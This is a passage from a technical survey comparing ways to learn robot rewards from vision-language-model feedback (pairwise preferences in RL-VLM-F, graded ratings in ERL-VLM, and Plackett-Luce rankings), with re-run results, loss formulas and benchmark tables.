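RL-VLM-F outperformed all four competing methods on every task and matched or beat the scripted teacher on all but Fold Cloth. CLIP and BLIP-2 solved only CartPole. On the water task, RL-VLM-F brought the glass to the target without spilling, while the competing methods either left the glass where it was or spilled a lot. On most tasks, its final performance also matched that of an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward.

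Later experiments support RL-VLM-F's own results better than the size of its lead. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* reports a re-run of the original code with Gemini-1.5-Pro. RL-VLM-F did about as well as before on Sweep Into and Open Drawer but worse on Soccer, while CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than in the original paper. Chen and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash and took the best checkpoint from each of three runs. RL-VLM-F reached 100% on all six of the original tasks they tried. CLIP also reached 100% on CartPole, Straighten Rope and Soccer, but only 67% on Sweep Into, 33% on Open Drawer and 0% on Pass Water. These figures probably understate the gap, because CLIP's performance fluctuates and taking the best checkpoint raises its scores. Results also depend heavily on the VLM and set-up, since re-runs in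 2026 put RL-VLM-F's success rate at opening a drawer at 34% (Wu and colleagues) and 92% (Katkuri and colleagues).

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V for Fold Cloth because Gemini-Pro did poorly on the task, possibly due to the visual complexity of a folded cloth. They could detect the problem because the simulator measured how well the cloth was folded. Someone without a true reward would have to watch the trained agent to find out that the vision-language model was unsuitable.

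### Beating the scripted teacher on Sweep Into

On the Sweep Into task, RL-VLM-F reached a higher success rate than the scripted teacher, which should have set an upper limit. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the teacher's hand-written reward, which gives the robot credit for grasping the cube even though it can push the cube into the hole without grasping it. The VLM's only instruction was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole".

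A simplified version of the reward from Chen and colleagues shows how this could mislead a teacher:

$$r = \max\big(2\cdot[\text{cube grasped}] + 6\cdot[\text{cube in hole}],\ 10\cdot[\text{cube close enough to hole}]\big)$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose one image shows the gripper holding the cube at the far side of the table, and the other shows the cube lying loose, just too far from the hole to count as a success. The first image scores 2 and the second scores 0, so the scripted teacher prefers the first, while a teacher that judges only the cube's distance from the hole prefers the second.

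The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it, for example by deleting the grasping term and running the scripted teacher again. They also plotted the learned reward along a recording of an expert completing each Meta-World task, and the result complicates the explanation. The reward was noisy, with many small dips. It was highest when the task was closest to complete on Open Drawer and Soccer, but not on Sweep Into. The learned reward was evidently good enough to train the policy, but this is weak evidence that it captured the goal better than the hand-written reward did.

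The result also affects how to interpret the other comparisons, because a scripted teacher is only as good as its reward function. A VLM that matches the teacher has matched the reward function a particular programmer wrote, including its flaws.

### Why raw scores failed

VLM Score used the same model, number of queries and query intervals, but did worse on every task. Its failure on Open Drawer is the easiest to explain. Most of the images showed a drawer that was shut or nearly shut, and the VLM probably scored most of them 0. The reward model learned to predict 0 for every image, even those from the expert's recording in which the drawer slid open. Since every action earned the same reward, the agent could not learn which actions were better.

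VLM Score trains its reward model by minimising the squared error between prediction and score. If 95% of images score 0 and 5% score 0.5, a model that always predicts 0 has an average loss of $0.05 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0125$. Learning to recognise the rare open drawer can therefore reduce the loss only slightly.

A constant reward does much worse when the labels are comparisons. It gives every preference a probability of 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for every label, however rare open drawers are. The reward model can reduce the loss only by giving different images different rewards. A comparison can also distinguish a drawer open 2 cm from a shut one, even if the VLM would give both a score of 0.

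Comparing images doesn't remove the shortage of useful ones. If both drawers are shut, the best answer is −1 and the query produces no label. This may happen often early in training, but the −1 answers don't push the reward towards a constant.

### How often the VLM is right

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true task progress, such as how far the drawer was open. They counted how often the VLM was correct, wrong or undecided in each group. As the difference grew, the VLM generally became more accurate and abstained less. This trend was clearest on CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

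The hardest pairs to compare are also the most common early in training, when the drawer has hardly moved in any image. As the agent improves, random pairs begin to include both shut and open drawers, and the labels should become more reliable. Telling a nearly open drawer from a fully open one remains hard, and an episode's success can depend on that difference.

The reward model can partly make up for the VLM's difficulty comparing similar images. Suppose the VLM can't tell which of two drawers is open wider when one is open 12 cm and the other 15 cm. When it compares each with a third drawer open 8 cm, it will probably pick the 15 cm drawer more reliably than the 12 cm one. From many such comparisons, the reward model can learn that 15 cm is better than 12 cm without a correct label for that pair.

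Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 100 image pairs per task. For each model they tried several prompts, including a single question that asks directly for the label, and a two-call prompt that first asks for a description of each image and a comparison, much as RL-VLM-F does. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on the six tasks that the two papers share:

| VLM | Prompt | CartPole | Straighten Rope | Pass Water | Soccer | Sweep Into | Open Drawer |
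|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Single question | 91 | 82 | 58 | 73 | 87 | 84 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Describe first | 91 | 84 | 70 | 87 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Single question | 48 | 50 | 49 | 84 | 50 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Describe first | 66 | 81 | 65 | 60 | 81 | 65 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Single question | 68 | 67 | 62 | 51 | 60 | 43 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Describe first | 56 | 61 | 56 | 45 | 46 | 51 |

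The second image showed an improvement in half the pairs. The test treated "unsure" and "the first is better" as the same answer, so a model that never chose the second image would score 50%. Even Gemini with the longer prompt got 9% to 30% of labels wrong, but its labels were good enough to train successful agents on all six tasks.

### One call or two

Wang and colleagues tested the second call by removing it. In a single prompt, they asked the same three questions and requested the label at the end of the reply. This version did worse than the two-call version on three of the four tasks tested (Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into and Straighten Rope).

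In Chen and colleagues' results, the benefit of the longer prompt seems to depend on the model. It raised GPT-4.1-nano's average accuracy across the six tasks from 55% to 70% and Gemini's from 79% to 84%, but lowered Phi-3.5's from 59% to 53%. Phi-3.5 has only about 4 billion parameters and may have trouble keeping a long answer coherent.

The questions about each image seem to matter more than the extra call. Chen and colleagues tried a two-call prompt without those questions, and with it Gemini labelled 64% of the drawer pairs correctly, compared with 84% for both the single question and the longer prompt. They used the single question with Gemini because it was accurate enough. Katkuri and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from the second call with GPT-5.6 Luna. For a current model, it makes sense to start with one call and add a second only if it helps on a small test set.

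### The help the method received

For the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the simulated robot transparent so that the VLM could focus on the object, moved the camera so that the object was clearly visible near the centre of the image, and started the gripper close to the object.

The first and third changes are connected. If the robot is invisible, all pictures of a shut drawer look the same wherever the gripper is. Neither the VLM nor the reward model can detect the gripper approaching the handle, so the agent gets no reward for moving closer. It has to move the drawer by chance before the critic can learn that states near the handle are valuable. Starting the gripper nearby makes that first contact much more likely. RL-VLM-F thus largely avoids the problem of reaching the handle, which accounts for half the points in Meta-World's own drawer reward.

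A real robot can't be made transparent, so Wang and colleagues suggest inpainting, using software to remove the arm from the picture and fill in the background. The filled-in background is a guess, and the arm is most likely to hide the handle just as it pulls the drawer. Leaving the robot visible would let the VLM reward the arm for approaching the handle, but the image would also contain more that the VLM could misinterpret.

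The starting position is easier to arrange. If the drawer is always in the same place, a short program can move the arm to the handle before each attempt. If the object's position varies, as with a cube on a table, the robot first has to find it, which RL-VLM-F doesn't train it to do.

A person has to judge where to place the camera for each task. According to the notes with the *RL-VLM-F* code, users should adjust the view when they add a Meta-World task. In 2026 Katkuri and colleagues still needed several attempts to find camera positions that worked, because the VLMs they tried were sensitive to the view. Müller and Kudenko kept the default camera, and on the drawer task Ovis2 labelled 48% of pairs correctly, no better than always choosing the same side. Their small model and single call may also have contributed to the low accuracy. When they added the reward RL-VLM-F learned from these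 labels to a simple reward for success, agents did worse on this task than with the simple reward alone.

Many of the later experiments repeat these changes. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* removes the robot from the images, Katkuri and colleagues make it transparent, and Chen and colleagues centre the object and start the gripper beside it. Their results show that the method works with other VLMs, but provide much less evidence of how well it would work without these changes.

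The amount of practice required is another obstacle to using RL-VLM-F on a real robot. Wu and colleagues trained a real arm with their own method. Each step took about a second, and a person put the object back after every 50 steps. Learning to open a drawer took 18,200 steps, or 364 resets. At the same speed, a million steps of RL-VLM-F would take nearly twelve days of continuous movement. With Meta-World's episodes of 500 steps, someone would have to close the drawer 2,000 times.

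## Grading one segment at a time: ERL-VLM

In RL-VLM-F's tests, asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse on every task than asking it to compare two images. ERL-VLM goes back to judging one segment at a time, but uses a scale of two or three words instead of a number. Tung Luu and five colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology presented the method at ICML 2025 in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Gemini-1.5-Pro rates a segment as, for example, bad, average or good, and the reward model learns to produce returns that fit the ratings. The feedback sessions and relabelling follow PEBBLE.

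*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) developed this kind of reward learning for human teachers. ERL-VLM replaces the human teacher with a VLM and fixes two problems that arise from the change.

### The case against pairs

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among three grades can carry up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Ratings also have an absolute meaning. A teacher can rate two terrible clips as bad, but if it only compares them, it can at best declare a tie.

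The figure of 1.58 bits assumes that all three grades are equally common, which they rarely are. If 5% of the images show an open drawer and the rest a shut one, a rating of "bad" or "good" carries only 0.29 bits on average. Random pairs provide even less information at this stage, because 90% of them show two shut drawers and RL-VLM-F discards those, so only about one query in ten produces a label. Pairs can become more informative than ratings later, when the images show drawers open by many different amounts. Most pairs then produce a label, and a comparison can distinguish a drawer open 12 cm from one open 15 cm, when both would be rated "good". White and colleagues concede that ratings may therefore teach a less refined reward, and they suggest starting with ratings and switching to pairs for the fine detail.

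Luu and colleagues also object that a query with two segments has roughly twice as much input as a query with one. People take longer to compare segments than to rate them, too. In White and colleagues' study, the 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons.

Their last objection concerns pairs of similar quality, where a VLM often reports a difference that doesn't exist. RL-VLM-F lets the VLM answer −1 for these pairs, but that wastes the query. With ratings, every answer can go into the training set, although the VLM can also misjudge a single image.

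### From a return to a grade

The reward model outputs a number and the teacher gives a word, so the method needs a formula that connects them, as the Bradley-Terry model does for pairs. It works in four steps:

1. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment. In the Meta-World experiments a segment is one image, so the return is a single reward.
2. Rescale the returns in the training batch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result $\tilde R$.
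3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into one band per grade. Place the boundaries so that each band holds as many segments as the teacher gave that grade.
4. Turn each segment's position relative to the bands into a probability for every grade.

Suppose a batch has ten images, of which the VLM rated five bad, three average and two good. The rescaled returns, in order, are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 0.35, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.7. Given these returns, the boundaries depend only on how many images received each rating, so the image with a return of 0.5 falls in the "average" band even if the VLM rated it bad. Training is meant to correct such mismatches.

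White and colleagues' formula for the probability of grade $i$, whose band runs from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative when the return lies inside the band and positive when it lies outside, so the band that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the probabilities differ. Luu and colleagues leave it out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, while White and colleagues illustrate theirs with $k = 30$. For the image with a return of 0.5, the choice matters a great deal:

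| Grade | Band | Product in the exponent | Probability with $k=1$ | Probability with $k=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.35 | 0.075 | 32% | 4% |
| Average | 0.35 to 0.7 | −0.03 | 36% | 94% |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | 0.10 | 32% | 2% |

With $k=1$, the three probabilities are nearly equal. This doesn't necessarily hurt training, because the loss still falls as the return moves in the right direction. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10 and found that those near 1 worked best in most cases.

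Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, criticise the formula for pulling all segments with the same rating towards the middle of their band, which would erase real differences between them. This criticism is roughly right for the middle grades but not for the top and bottom ones. Multiplying out the product gives every grade's exponent the same $\tilde R^2$ term, which cancels. The remaining terms make the top grade more likely as the return rises all the way to 1. With two grades and a boundary at $b$, the formula reduces to a logistic curve, $P(\text{good}) = 1/(1+e^{-k(\tilde R-b)})$.

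*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) raises a different objection, that cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades and treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. But ERL-VLM computes every grade's probability from the same return, so its loss does take the order into account. In the example with $k=1$, an image that the VLM rated good has a 22% probability of that grade if its return is 0, 32% if it is 0.5 and 43% if it is 1.

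### When almost every rating is "bad"

Early in training the drawer is nearly always shut, so nearly every rating is "bad" and many batches may contain no other grade. In such a batch, the "bad" band covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and there is no evidence about which images are better. Luu and colleagues found that the reward model tended to predict the dominant grade for everything, even though Gemini's ratings were reasonable. RL-VLM-F's raw scores failed in much the same way.

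White and colleagues had already identified this imbalance as a weakness of ratings, and it also occurs with human raters. When Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots, some participants gave certain grades to only one clip. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem because each has a winner and a loser, however good or bad the two segments are.

ERL-VLM corrects for the imbalance between grades in two ways. It uses stratified sampling, so that every batch includes examples of every grade collected so far, and it gives rarer grades more weight in the loss, so that the many bad images don't outweigh the few good ones. On Meta-World, the imbalance also eases over time because the share of "good" ratings grows as the agent improves.

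### Wrong ratings and mean absolute error

Cross-entropy is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the grade the teacher gave. As with pairs, one wrong label can therefore produce a huge loss. ERL-VLM uses the mean absolute error (MAE) instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i |\mu(i) - P(i)|$$

Here $\mu(i)$ is 1 for the grade the VLM gave and 0 for the others. The sum equals $2(1-P)$, so the loss on any single label is at most 2.

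Luu and colleagues chose MAE because it is provably robust to wrong labels. The proof comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, and it depends on a simple property. Whatever the network predicts, adding up the MAE for all three possible labels gives 4. Suppose the loss with the correct label is $\ell$, and with probability $\eta$ the teacher gives one of the two wrong grades, each equally often. The expected loss is then

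$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \frac{\eta}{2}(4-\ell) = 2\eta + \Big(1-\frac{3\eta}{2}\Big)\ell$$

As long as fewer than two thirds of the labels are wrong, the factor in front of $\ell$ is positive, so the prediction that is best with the noisy labels is also best with clean ones. With two grades, the limit is one half. Cross-entropy doesn't have this guarantee because it lacks the constant sum.

However, this proof assumes uniform noise, meaning that every image is equally likely to get a wrong label and that all wrong grades are equally likely. Ghosh and colleagues also cover errors that depend on the image or the true grade, but under stricter conditions. The full guarantee then requires that the loss on clean labels can reach zero. When errors depend on the image, the error rate for each image must also stay below the limit.

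A VLM's errors are unlikely to meet these conditions. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the images from one expert recording per task ten times, and compared the ratings with whether the task was complete at that moment. Gemini was right 90% of the time on Sweep Into, 67% on Soccer and 65% on Drawer Open, and these figures varied by only about four percentage points between repetitions. They take the small variation as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor, but it also suggests that the errors aren't random. The Soccer recording has about 60 images, so random errors would make the accuracy vary by six points or more. Gemini probably misjudges mostly the same images each time, which means its error rate on those images is close to 100%. No loss function can recover the right grades from such labels.

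The formula also creates problems for the guarantee. With $k=1$, the probability of the correct grade in the ten-image example never exceeds 44%, so the MAE can't reach zero or even fall below about 1.1. The band boundaries also depend on how many ratings of each grade the VLM gave, including wrong ones, and the proof doesn't account for this dependence.

When Luu and colleagues removed ERL-VLM's parts one at a time, MAE still helped more than any other change. It is hard to say why it helped so much. If their code follows the printed formula, cross-entropy limits the influence of wrong labels almost as well as MAE here, because the probabilities never get close to 0. In the example, cross-entropy gives a wrong label at most about twice the influence of a correct one. The code may use a larger $k$, or some of the difference may be chance, since each version ran only three times.

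The benefit of MAE nearly disappears with preference labels. Luu and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they used MAE in RL-VLM-F, and Müller and Kudenko saw none with labels from their small VLM. Luu and colleagues suggest that ambiguous pairs hurt RL-VLM-F more than wrong labels do. RL-VLM-F also has less to gain from MAE because its reward model's bounded output already limits the loss from a wrong preference.

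MAE has a reputation for training deep networks poorly, and *L_DMI* (2019) mentions this as a reason later researchers combined it with cross-entropy. The small reward network in the Meta-World experiments didn't seem to have this problem. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) derives new losses with the same constant-sum property and reports promising results on several kinds of noise, including natural noise.

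### A robot arm and a kitchen

Luu and colleagues tested ERL-VLM on three of RL-VLM-F's Meta-World tasks. They used 10,000 queries per task, making 50 queries every 5,000 steps. They compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F, CLIP, RoboCLIP and the benchmark's own reward, and ran each method three times. ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F did about equally well on Drawer Open, but ERL-VLM was clearly better on Sweep Into and Soccer. On the expert recordings, ERL-VLM's learned reward also followed the true progress more closely than RL-VLM-F's and was less noisy.

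The other test used ALFRED, a simulator in which an agent follows written instructions around a house. The agent has a first-person view and chooses one of 12 actions, such as moving ahead, turning left or opening something, along with the object to act on. Luu and colleagues chose 20 kitchen tasks from 10 scenes. In one scene, the agent has to "pick up the mug in the coffee maker" and then chill it in the fridge. A single policy learns all 20 tasks, using the benchmark's own instructions, which crowd workers wrote. This makes ALFRED a harder test of the VLM than Meta-World, where the images don't show the robot.

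The query budget was 1,500 across all 20 tasks, or 75 per task. ERL-VLM outperformed RL-VLM-F, CLIP and RoboCLIP on all four types of task: picking up, putting down, cooling and cleaning objects. RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. On the picking-up and putting-down tasks, ERL-VLM also outperformed training on the environment's own reward, which is sparse and given only for success.

For every method, Luu and colleagues put three human demonstrations of each task in the replay buffer before training. Both ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F then used about 1,000 of the 1,500 queries to warm up the reward model, which left roughly 25 per task for the agent's later behaviour.

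Gemini's ratings of the kitchen segments were inconsistent. In one segment the agent moves towards the coffee maker, and Gemini rates each step "bad" until just before the agent picks up the mug. In another it rates similar steps "average", although the agent then picks up a bowl from the sink. The prompt allows "average" for steps that seem critical to reaching the goal, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

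### Two, three or four grades

Two grades worked best on Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not. Three worked best on Drawer Open, where "average" can describe a partly open drawer. Four grades did worse than the best setting on both tasks.

Gemini's repeated ratings of the drawer recording fit this pattern. With three grades, the ratings mostly rose as the drawer opened. With two, Gemini sometimes rated a fully open drawer bad, and with four it occasionally rated one bad or very bad. Luu and colleagues recommend a check like this before choosing the scale for a new task. It needs only a recording of the task being done and a few hundred calls to the model.

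People seem to cope with longer scales. In White and colleagues' study, one of the researchers rated a simulated running robot, and 3 to 7 grades worked better than 2 or 8. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study chose their own number of grades and used between 4 and 12.

Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing instead of MAE on Drawer Open, softening each rating much as Lee and colleagues had softened preference labels. Smoothing didn't help, possibly because it assumes a fixed rate of random errors, and nobody knows the real rate in advance.

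### A real Sawyer arm

For the real-robot experiment, a person guided a Sawyer arm by remote control through 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks. Gemini rated the recorded images, a reward model learned from the ratings, and the policy learned offline, from the recordings alone. The arm therefore never had to practise by trial and error. Luu and colleagues compared the result with behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the demonstrations, and with the same offline learner using a sparse reward of 1 at the last step of each demonstration:

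| Method | Sweep a bowl | Open a drawer | Pick up a banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Sparse reward | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| ERL-VLM | 73% | 60% | 47% |

The gain over the sparse reward was 16 to 23 percentage points. In the drawer task, only ERL-VLM's policy, out of the three, positioned the gripper correctly on the handle and pulled. Gemini had clear criteria to judge by. The bowl had to cross a red line on the table, and the drawer counted as open once a green line was fully visible.

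This is useful evidence that a VLM's ratings can improve on a sparse reward outside a simulator. It doesn't show whether ratings work better than preferences, because the experiment didn't include a preference-based method.

### Do ratings beat preferences?

Most of ERL-VLM's advantage over RL-VLM-F comes from ALFRED. Luu and colleagues attribute it to the small budget, arguing that 75 comparisons are too few to learn a reward from. They didn't try a larger budget, so it is unclear whether RL-VLM-F would have caught up.

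In ALFRED, the same number of queries also produced many more ratings than preferences. Gemini rated each step in a segment separately under the rating prompt, but gave one verdict on two whole segments under the preference prompt. At a dozen steps per segment, 75 queries yield about 900 ratings but at most 75 preferences. The ratings also show which step mattered. The ALFRED results therefore mostly show the benefit of getting many labels from one query. A prompt that compared individual steps might have narrowed the gap.

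On Meta-World, where each query gives at most one label, the case for ratings is weaker. ERL-VLM matched RL-VLM-F on one task and beat it on two, including Soccer, where the re-run of RL-VLM-F fell short of its original result. RL-VLM-F also solved all three tasks in the re-run by Chen and colleagues, at least at its best checkpoints. The methods also differed in more than the type of label. For Sweep Into, ERL-VLM's instruction was to place the cube "so that it lies on the square hole", while RL-VLM-F's was to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole. ERL-VLM also used two grades on some tasks and three on another, while RL-VLM-F's answer format stayed the same.

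All the ratings came from one model, Gemini-1.5-Pro. Other VLMs may be better at rating single images than at comparing pairs, or the reverse. In Chen and colleagues' tests of preference labels, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, scored 50% on all three Meta-World tasks, the same as always giving one answer. It is an open question whether such a model could still rate single images usefully, and whether a 2026 model would do any worse at comparing pairs than at rating.

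Experiments with scripted teachers test ratings without a VLM's errors. White and colleagues found that ratings could beat preferences on two simulated walking robots, depending on the number of grades. Five or six grades beat preferences on one robot, and two or three did on the other. Kharyal and colleagues compared their own rating method, R4, with PEBBLE and two other preference-based methods on six tasks with simulated walking and running robots. With the same number of labels, R4 matched or beat all of them on every task, and its final returns were significantly higher on four. The preference-based methods needed twice as many segments for their labels. R4 also selected segments differently and collected more feedback early on, so ratings may not fully explain its advantage.

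R4 turns ratings back into a ranking. It draws one segment of each grade, sorts them by predicted return, and penalises the reward model when the order doesn't match the grades. This removes the need for band boundaries and lets segments with the same rating have different returns. Kharyal and colleagues' theory assumes ratings without errors, and their experiments used ratings from scripted teachers and people, so R4's tolerance for a VLM's mistakes is untested.

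Larger reward models for robots have also mixed the two kinds of label. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes Robo-Reward, which learns to grade a whole episode from 1 to 5, and Robometer, which adds comparisons between pairs of trajectories to improve its estimates of progress.

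## Ranking several images at once: Plackett-Luce reward learning

In August 2026, Srivalli Katkuri, Maxwell Kawada and Juan Wachs of Purdue University had a VLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three, four or five images per call. Their reward model learns from the whole ranking through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two items. They believe they are the first to train a reward model on a VLM's rankings in this way.

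A ranking of five images has 120 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, while a choice between two carries at most one. It also implies ten pairwise preferences. People struggle with long lists, and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a recommendation to show them at most seven options. A VLM doesn't get tired, but it may still be unable to order five similar images.

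The prompt requires a complete ranking even when the differences are subtle, so Luna can't declare a tie or abstain. Suppose the drawer is open in one image and shut in the other four. Four of the ten implied preferences are then meaningful, and the other six are guesses, because the drawer is shut in both images. Random guesses do little harm because they average out to a tie. But if Luna bases its guesses on something irrelevant, such as a shadow, the reward model can learn to reward the shadow.

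### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the teacher picks the best of all $K$ images, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each choice, an image's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Multiplying the choices together gives the probability of the whole ranking:

$$P[\sigma^{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \sigma^{(K)}] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r(\sigma^{(j)})}$$

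Here $\sigma^{(1)}$ is the image the teacher ranked best and $\sigma^{(K)}$ the one it ranked worst. The last factor is always 1, because only one image is left to pick. With two images, that leaves a single factor:

$$P[\sigma^{(1)} \succ \sigma^{(2)}] = \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(1)})}{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(1)}) + \exp \hat r(\sigma^{(2)})}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. As with pairs, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability.

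Suppose image A shows an open drawer, B a half-open one and C a shut one, and the reward model gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of picking A first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 0.67$. The probability of then picking B over C is $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.73$. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$ and a loss of 0.72. A reward model that gave all three images the same reward would assign every ranking a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79.

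Only the differences between rewards matter, so rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give the same result. The tanh keeps the reward network's output between −1 and 1, so a ranking of three images can have a probability of at most about 0.49. For five images with rewards spaced evenly across that range, the probability of the correct ranking is only about 6%. The loss on longer rankings therefore stays substantial even when the reward model orders every image correctly.

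### Splitting a ranking into pairs

One could also split the ranking A, B, C into the pairwise preferences A over B, B over C and A over C, and train on each with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A ranking of $K$ images gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. OpenAI used this approach to train InstructGPT, a language model, on human rankings.

With the same rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two losses compare as follows:

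| Teacher's ranking | Plackett-Luce probability | Plackett-Luce loss | Total loss over three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| B, A, C | 22% | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| A, C, B | 18% | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| C, B, A | 2% | 3.72 | 4.75 |

The losses are similar, though Plackett-Luce penalises a swap of the two best images less than a swap of the two worst. Splitting the ranking into pairs also treats the three preferences as independent, although A over C already follows from the other two. With these rewards, three independent comparisons would form a cycle about 13% of the time, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The split loss doesn't account for the fact that a ranking can't contain such a cycle.

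In theory, the full likelihood should make better use of each ranking. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the true reward if the teacher's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the true reward is a linear function of known features. With enough data, the full likelihood's estimates vary less.

Experiments have tended to favour splitting rankings into pairs. When Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) tried both losses in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, splitting performed better and took less computation. They also proved a bound on the policy's shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of items ranked at once, provided the algorithm chooses informative items to rank. Going from two items to five would lower that bound by 37%.

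Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same on eight Meta-World tasks with recorded behaviour and a scripted teacher. With 1,000 labels, the pairwise loss gave a higher success rate on six tasks and the listwise loss on two. However, their listwise loss was only an approximation that considered each segment's chance of coming first and used target scores assigned by rank.

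The same work suggests that rankings are useful even if they are then split into pairs. Choi and colleagues built ranked lists from ordinary comparisons, using binary search to insert each new segment. One of the researchers gave 200 labels for a button-pressing task with each method. With rewards learned using the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the agent reached a 78% success rate with preferences from the ranked lists and 38% with independent pairs. A list ranks each segment against many others, which shows roughly how much better it is. A VLM that ranks reliably could supply such a list in one call.

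Longer rankings have another theoretical advantage when some preferences are nearly certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) showed that a small change in one preference can then cause a large change in another, and that Plackett-Luce models of more than two items are less sensitive to this than Bradley-Terry models. The advantage probably matters little here, because the tanh limit keeps every pairwise preference probability between 12% and 88%.

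None of this work used a VLM as the teacher. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds of choosing image A over image B don't depend on which other images are in the set, and a VLM may well violate that assumption. Wu and colleagues saw a VLM confuse features of two images, and ranking five images gives it more chances to do so.

### The training runs

Each run lasted 100,000 steps, split into 200 iterations of one 500-step episode. Katkuri and colleagues collected only one new episode per iteration because a physical robot can't easily return to the same starting state to try several alternatives. The first 18 iterations were PEBBLE's exploration phase. In each of the other 182, the program sent four queries, refitted the reward model on all labels so far, relabelled the replay buffer and updated the policy.

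That makes 728 queries per run. Katkuri and colleagues call this budget conservative, but they query at a similar rate to *RL-VLM-F*, once every 125 steps compared with once every 100. The total is small mainly because their runs are a tenth as long.

The program drew images uniformly from the replay buffer, which kept every image from the run. By the end, the latest episode made up only 0.5% of the buffer, so even four rankings of five images each would include an image from that episode in only about one in ten iterations. Most of Luna's judgements late in training therefore concerned older behaviour.

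They compared four ways of collecting and using labels:

- Plackett-Luce, with three, four or five images per call.
- Split rankings, with the same prompt and number of images but the Bradley-Terry loss on the implied pairs.
- Single-call pairs, in which Luna ranks two images.
- RL-VLM-F, with its original two calls per pair and the option to answer −1.

Every version ran with five random seeds on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The policy was tested in 20 episodes at the end of each run. An oracle based on the simulator's own reward served as a reference.

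All the methods received more detailed goals than the original RL-VLM-F used. The drawer prompt contained an instruction to prefer the image in which the drawer was visibly farther open, rather than just giving an open drawer as the goal. For the button, Luna had to compare the exposed length of the shaft behind the red cap, and look at the position of the fingertips only if the lengths were tied. Writing such a prompt is easier than writing a reward function, but someone still has to work out which visible feature measures progress.

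### No clear winner

The table shows the average success rate and its standard error, in per cent:

| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Split rankings, 3 images | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
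| Split rankings, 4 images | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
| Split rankings, 5 images | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |
| Single-call pairs | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
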